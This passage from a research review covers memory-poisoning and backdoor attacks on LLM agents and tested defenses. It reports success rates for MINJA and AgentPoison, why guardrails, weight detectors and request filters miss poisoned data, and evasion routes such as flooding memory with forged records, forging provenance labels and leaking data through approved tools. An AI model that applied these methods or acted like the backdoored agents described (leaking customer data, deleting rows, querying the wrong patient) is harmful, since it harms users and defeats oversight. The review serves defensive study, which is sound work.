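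The tests covered a shopping agent, a health-record agent with two hospital databases, and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests made the agent produce the intended false reasoning, which the team counted as a successful injection. The agent then reproduced that reasoning in response to 76.8% of later requests about the victim's term, which is the attack success rate. This rate ranged from 57% for swapped patient numbers to 99% for the GPT-4o shopping agent.

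Dong and colleagues counted the false reasoning itself, so ordinary errors could not inflate the result as they did in the AgentPoison question-answering tests. The attack had little effect on harmless tasks, except in question answering, where accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 10 percentage points. The team attributes this drop to bad records crowding useful examples out of the lookup.

MINJA depends on shared memory, and its tests also gave the attacker a large share of the traffic. For the shopping and health-record agents, the attacker sent 15 different requests alongside 50 harmless ones, which is almost a quarter of the total before counting the shortened repeats. A busy hospital system would receive far more ordinary requests for each one an attacker sent. The health-record and question-answering agents also stored every completed task, with no user feedback to filter out bad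 ones.

### Does a well-filled memory protect an agent?

Dong and colleagues varied the number of harmless requests while keeping the number of attack requests fixed. On one hospital database, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 harmless requests to 31.1% with 100. On the other, it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it barely changed. They suggest the rate fell more on the first database because its requests were short and worded alike for every patient, so harmless records about other patients matched the victim's request almost as well as the planted ones did.

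Chen and colleagues had seen the same effect while preparing their own tests. Their health-record agent started with only four records in memory, and almost every rival attack succeeded against it. They enlarged the memory to about 700 records to make the comparison harder.

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest drop in attack success in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They repeated MINJA on a health-record agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 8B. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama. Those rates fell to about 7% and 0% when the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim.

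The two models seem to have resisted the attack for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent usually retrieved legitimate records instead of the planted ones. With Llama, it retrieved the planted instructions almost every time, but the model followed the good examples next to them. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose again to 38% and 27%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports more generally that storing and retrieving records freely helps an agent with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

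The experiment by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that a real health system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way. It used one pair of patients, one test question and two small, already dated models. The attacker sent only two poisoned requests, far fewer than in the original study, and a variant with four did no better. The agent also compared requests letter by letter instead of by embedding, which put the planted records at a disadvantage because they contained a second patient number that the victim's request did not.

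A planted record competes only with the records most similar to the victim's request, so the total number of records is also a poor measure of protection. A million records about other matters do little to protect a patient whom the memory has never mentioned, and an attacker can choose such a patient. In an extreme case from AgentPoison, 20 planted records among 23,000 took over the driving agent's lookup in about four out of five tests. *SMSR* (2026), which develops a defense with formal guarantees, derives a mathematical bound on how much legitimate memories dilute planted ones.

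Whether memory poisoning works also depends on how the memory system stores information. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes Zombie Agents, an earlier attack in which a malicious web page gets a browsing agent to save hostile instructions, because it worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. A system that deletes duplicates would prevent this. Many newer systems go further and keep only selected facts, which they rewrite before storage, but *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that selective storage is not by itself a safeguard.

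A July 2026 benchmark, also called *MemPoison*, tested ten agents with no defense in place. They answered 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories, but poisoned memories moved 55% to 67% of their responses toward the attacker's target. Text that entered memory through a tool's output or from another agent did more damage than text typed by a user. Checking only what users type would therefore leave the more dangerous channels open.

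## Which defenses have been tested, and how well do they work?

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, in the agent's memory, or in the agent's actions as it works. A useful defense must catch attacks and have a low false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Because triggers are rare, even a modest false positive rate can make most alarms false. If one task in 1,000 contains the trigger, a detector that catches every attack with a 5% false positive rate raises about 50 false alarms for each real attack.

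### Screening the training data

Guardrail models are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them on their poisoned datasets to test whether a careful developer could remove the poisoned examples before training. The first figure in each cell is the share of poisoned examples caught, and the second is the false positive rate.

| Guardrail | Web, direct poisoning | Customer service, direct poisoning | Web, environment poisoning | Customer service, environment poisoning |
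|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

No guardrail caught more than 7.8% of the directly poisoned examples. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which reached that figure, also flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones, because it flagged the addresses and card numbers common in customer-service conversations instead of the attack.

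AprielGuard did much better on the web data from environment poisoning, catching 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false positives. These examples contain the attacker's full instructions, which are probably easier to recognize than a trigger that reads like a privacy notice. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none of them, and Boisvert and colleagues think the injected instructions manipulated these guardrails too.

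Even AprielGuard would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples in the dataset (the team gives 372). In the direct poisoning tests, the backdoor began to appear at 225 poisoned examples and worked almost every time at 454, so the filtered data could well still create a backdoor. The team did not test this by training a model on the filtered data, and the 225 figure comes from a different trigger and a somewhat smaller dataset.

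For the customer-service data, the team calculates that the most sensitive guardrail would miss 158 of 200 poisoned examples, when 100 had been enough for the attack to succeed 97% of the time. The calculation counts an example as caught only if the guardrail flagged the right message in it. Discarding every conversation with any flag would probably remove more poisoned examples by accident, but it would also remove about half of the harmless data.

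Boisvert and colleagues attribute the poor results to judging inputs and outputs in isolation. Sending a customer's details to a server can be correct in one task and a leak in another, so a screen would need information about the user's goal and all the earlier steps. Even with that context, it would miss the translation attack, because no single example is wrong. A developer could notice the attack only by comparing many examples and seeing that one tool appears too often.

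Poisoned web text is even harder to screen. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need to catch nearly all the poison, which made up at most 0.1% of their training text. Their most effective poisoned documents also read like ordinary technical prose, with no conversation format or unusual string for a filter to find.

### Inspecting the model

A developer who has only the finished model can look for unusual activity inside it. Yang and colleagues tried this with DAN, a detector designed for text classifiers. As a model writes a thought, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. The detector measures how far the hidden state *h* of a new thought lies from those of clean thoughts:

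$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}.$$

Here μ is the average clean hidden state, and Σ describes how clean states vary. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to shifts in directions where clean states vary little.

The team set the alarm threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of clean examples. At that setting, it missed 95–96% of the attacks with a trigger in the request and all of those with a trigger in an observation. Even when the team gave it the step at which the trigger appeared, which no real defender would know, it missed 83–91% of the request attacks and all of the observation attacks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the planted behavior is too small a part of the thought to stand out, often just a short phrase in a long text.

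Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, a detector that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find the few directions in which training changed the model most. It then runs the model on clean examples and records how strongly the internal activity lines up with those directions. It flags any later task for which this measure falls outside the range seen on the clean examples.

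The detector flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless airline tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. Its perfect detection rate is therefore very little evidence that it can distinguish attacks from harmless tasks.

The detector struggled because the clean examples that defined its normal range didn't match the agents' real work closely enough. For the airline agent, they were mostly general tool-use conversations, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal to the detector. For the web agent, they were 10,000 trajectories from the same test websites, but another project had collected them, and the match was still too poor. The detector might do much better with clean examples that closely resemble the agent's real work, but a developer would need to gather them for each new use and be sure they were clean.

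A defense's success against one kind of attack is also weak evidence that it will work against others. For their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested defenses from before, during and after fine-tuning against attacks from the same three phases. They found that a defense designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Filtering requests and stored records

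A filter can protect an agent's memory by checking requests as they arrive, records before the agent saves them, or records after the agent retrieves them. Chen and colleagues tested two request filters against AgentPoison. The first blocks requests with high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them a low probability. The second uses a language model to reword each request to try to break the trigger.

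On the driving agent, the perplexity filter lowered AgentPoison's end-to-end success from 57% to 47%, and rewording lowered it to 50%. Neither defense helped the question-answering agent, where the attack succeeded 59% of the time without a defense, 61% with the filter, and 62% with rewording. A perplexity filter is less useful against AgentPoison because the attack favors triggers that read as plausible text. On the driving agent, the same filter cut the success of a rival attack with gibberish triggers from 38% to 5%.

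The main text of the AgentPoison paper reports results for only these two agents and concludes that the attack withstands both defenses. An appendix reports a much better result for defenders on the health-record agent, where rewording cut the retrieval of planted records from 98.9% to 34.0% and the attack's end-to-end success from 58.3% to 17.0%. Accuracy did not fall; it was 75% with the defense and 73% without it.

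In a separate test, the team reworded only the trigger and kept its meaning, and the attack still succeeded 50% of the time. The defense probably worked because the rewording model often dropped the trigger, a two-token phrase unrelated to the medical question.

The MINJA attack uses no odd phrase that a defense could remove, so Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check requests for signs of manipulation. They wrote one instruction describing the kind of switch used against the health-record agent and a general one to flag anything risky.

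| Agent | Attack requests caught, tailored check | Attack requests caught, general check | Harmless requests flagged, general check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, patient numbers | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Health records, medications | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The tailored check worked very well against the attack it described but failed against the others. The general check flagged 68% of harmless requests on the patient-number database, which would make it unusable there. But on the medication database it caught 90% of attack requests and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones, so the team's pessimism about this kind of check isn't warranted in every case. Dong and colleagues also found that planted and normal records were too mixed in embedding space for a similarity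 filter to separate them.

### Comparing records with one another

A planted record often looks harmless on its own, so Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, compare the records that an agent retrieves for the same task. Their system works out the line of reasoning that each record would lead to. If one differs sharply from the rest, the system sets it aside and saves it as a lesson about what to avoid. These lessons are meant to prevent a cycle described in the paper, in which an agent stores a bad result, later retrieves it as a precedent, and becomes more likely to repeat the error. Chu reports that the system mitigated more than 95% of attacks and reduced throughput by about 15%.

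This method can work only if most of the retrieved records are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard is effective against an attack that plants few records but fails against FARMA. FARMA floods the memory with forged records that are consistent with one another, until the genuine ones look like the exceptions.

That paper also proposes a competing defense, so its assessment is not neutral, but the AgentPoison results point to the same weakness. In that attack, the retrieved records were usually all planted, which would leave no genuine record to contradict them. Chen and colleagues had already raised this objection to an earlier defense that processed each retrieved record separately and then combined the results.

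There is little other outside evidence on A-MemGuard. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark, tested an adapted version because the benchmark's memory system lacked some parts the original needs. The adapted version also skipped the consensus check when there was only one record. *MEMSAD* (2026) does not include a direct comparison with A-MemGuard because A-MemGuard's public code was unavailable at submission.

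MEMSAD screens each record before the agent saves it. This takes about 2 milliseconds per record and adds no time to later requests, whereas A-MemGuard must repeat its comparison at every lookup. The two could work together, with A-MemGuard catching poisoned records that MEMSAD misses.

*MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, checks the metadata of records for signs of a coordinated attack, such as many entries made at the same time or by the same writer. A language model then judges the borderline cases. An attacker could avoid detection by planting very few records. AgentPoison still had an average retrieval success rate of 62% with a single planted record.

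### Labeling records and separating users

A provenance label shows where a record came from, such as a user, a web page or another agent. An agent can use these labels to avoid treating text from a web page as a trusted example. The defense in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* uses these labels to track untrusted text as it spreads through the memory. According to *MemSentry* (2026), *SMSR* adds a cryptographic tag to each record, which makes the label harder to forge.

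*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping untrusted records in a separate store. The software around the agent would move an entry into trusted memory only if it had a fixed structure and carried little authority. This prevents a web page from adding free-form instructions to trusted memory, but it also prevents the agent from keeping useful free-form notes there. The paper presents this loss as an acceptable tradeoff for safety.

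Labels help only if they are reliable. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes a defense that checks records when agents write, retrieve, promote or share them. According to the paper, forged labels could get past it, as could attacks that stay below the alarm threshold at every step. In one of the paper's tests, the software set some labels based on which agents were the attackers, information a real defender would not have.

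Even an accurate label doesn't show that a record is true. In MINJA, the agent itself writes the bad record in response to a real user's request, so the label would be correct. It would protect the victim only if the agent also distrusted records from other users.

Giving each user a separate memory would prevent attackers from poisoning other users' memories through ordinary requests. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could still take over the victim's account, but this is much harder than sending ordinary requests, so separation would stop most would-be attackers. It would not protect against poisoned web pages or emails that the victim's own agent reads.

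The larger drawback of separate memories is that they make agents less useful. Many agents share one memory because they need examples from a wide range of tasks. With separate memories, each new user would start with few records or none, and nearly empty memories were the easiest to poison in the tests described earlier.

Dong and colleagues also argue that several accounts working together could get around a limit on requests per user, and that deleting old records would not help against an attacker who strikes just before the victim uses the agent. They did not test any of these measures.

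### Monitoring the agent as it works

Guardrails can also monitor a running agent. Boisvert and colleagues used Granite Guardian and another guardrail, LlamaFirewall, to check the agent's observations and actions and end the task if either looked malicious. The guardrails rarely stopped attacks. After environment poisoning, the customer-service agent still leaked data in 100% of triggered tests with either guardrail. For the web agent, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 92% to 85%, and Granite Guardian made no meaningful difference. The false positive rate was no more than about 3% in the tests that reported it.

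Few defenses are still designed specifically for backdoored agents, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026). *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, ReAgent, which makes two comparisons. At each step, the agent's own model checks whether the action matches the thought before it. After the task, the model reconstructs the user's request from the thoughts alone, and ReAgent compares this reconstruction with the real request.

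An attacker who avoids one check is more likely to be caught by the other. Suppose a user asks an agent to update some rows in a database, and the backdoor makes it delete them. If the agent's thought mentions only the update, the deletion doesn't match the thought. If the thought mentions the deletion, the reconstructed request will too, and it won't match what the user asked for.

Li, Liang and colleagues tested ReAgent on database, operating-system and shopping agents, with half of the training data poisoned. In one database attack, where the agent's thoughts also contained the malicious plan, only 4% of the malicious actions escaped detection, compared with more than 90% under the competing defenses. Rewording the request failed here because the trigger word expressed what the user wanted, so any faithful rewording kept it. The team describes ReAgent's false positive rates as marginal.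 Some false alarms arose when ReAgent's reconstruction of the request added a detail missing from the original.

The 4% figure measures detection, not prevention, because the second check runs only after the task is complete, when the agent may already have deleted the rows. ReAgent also relies on the compromised model to check its own behavior, so an attacker who controls the training could try to make the model pass both checks. Neither check would catch the translation attack, because choosing one suitable tool over another is consistent with both the thought and the request.

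### Limiting what the agent can do

Instead of trying to detect the backdoor, a developer can restrict the agent's actions:

- Least privilege gives the agent only the permissions that its task requires.
- A sandbox runs the agent's commands in an isolated environment, where they can't reach other files or networks.
- An allow-list names the commands, tools or addresses that the agent may use and blocks everything else.
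- Human confirmation makes the agent wait for a person's approval before a risky step.

These measures work without knowledge of the trigger because they apply to the action itself. For example, a sandbox with no internet access would block the script download in Hu and colleagues' attack, whatever the trigger. Hu and colleagues find this approach especially attractive when the trigger is an everyday file path, which a developer can't remove from requests without making the agent less useful.

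They recommend all four measures, along with classifiers that screen each action, but did not measure how well any of them stops their backdoor. The other attack papers described here tested detectors, filters and further training, but not permissions or sandboxes. Across research on agent security, Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 (42%) included a direct test. Strong protection was uncommon among those 278.

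Restrictions work best when the agent never needs to perform the action the attacker wants, and are weaker when the attacker can use a permitted tool. Boisvert and colleagues note that if a company blocked connections to outside servers, a backdoored agent could still email the data through an approved service or change an account's permissions. An allow-list of recipients would stop some of these leaks, but a customer-service agent has to write to addresses that nobody can list in advance.

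An attack that alters a middle step but leaves the result correct is even harder to catch. In the translation attack, the agent uses a permitted tool, and neither the action nor the answer looks wrong. When MINJA makes a health-record agent look up the wrong patient, the agent runs an ordinary database query that the doctor may be entitled to run, so Dong and colleagues expect permission controls to miss it. A person who approved every query could notice the wrong patient number, but only by checking each query against the original request, which would take much of the time the agent saves.
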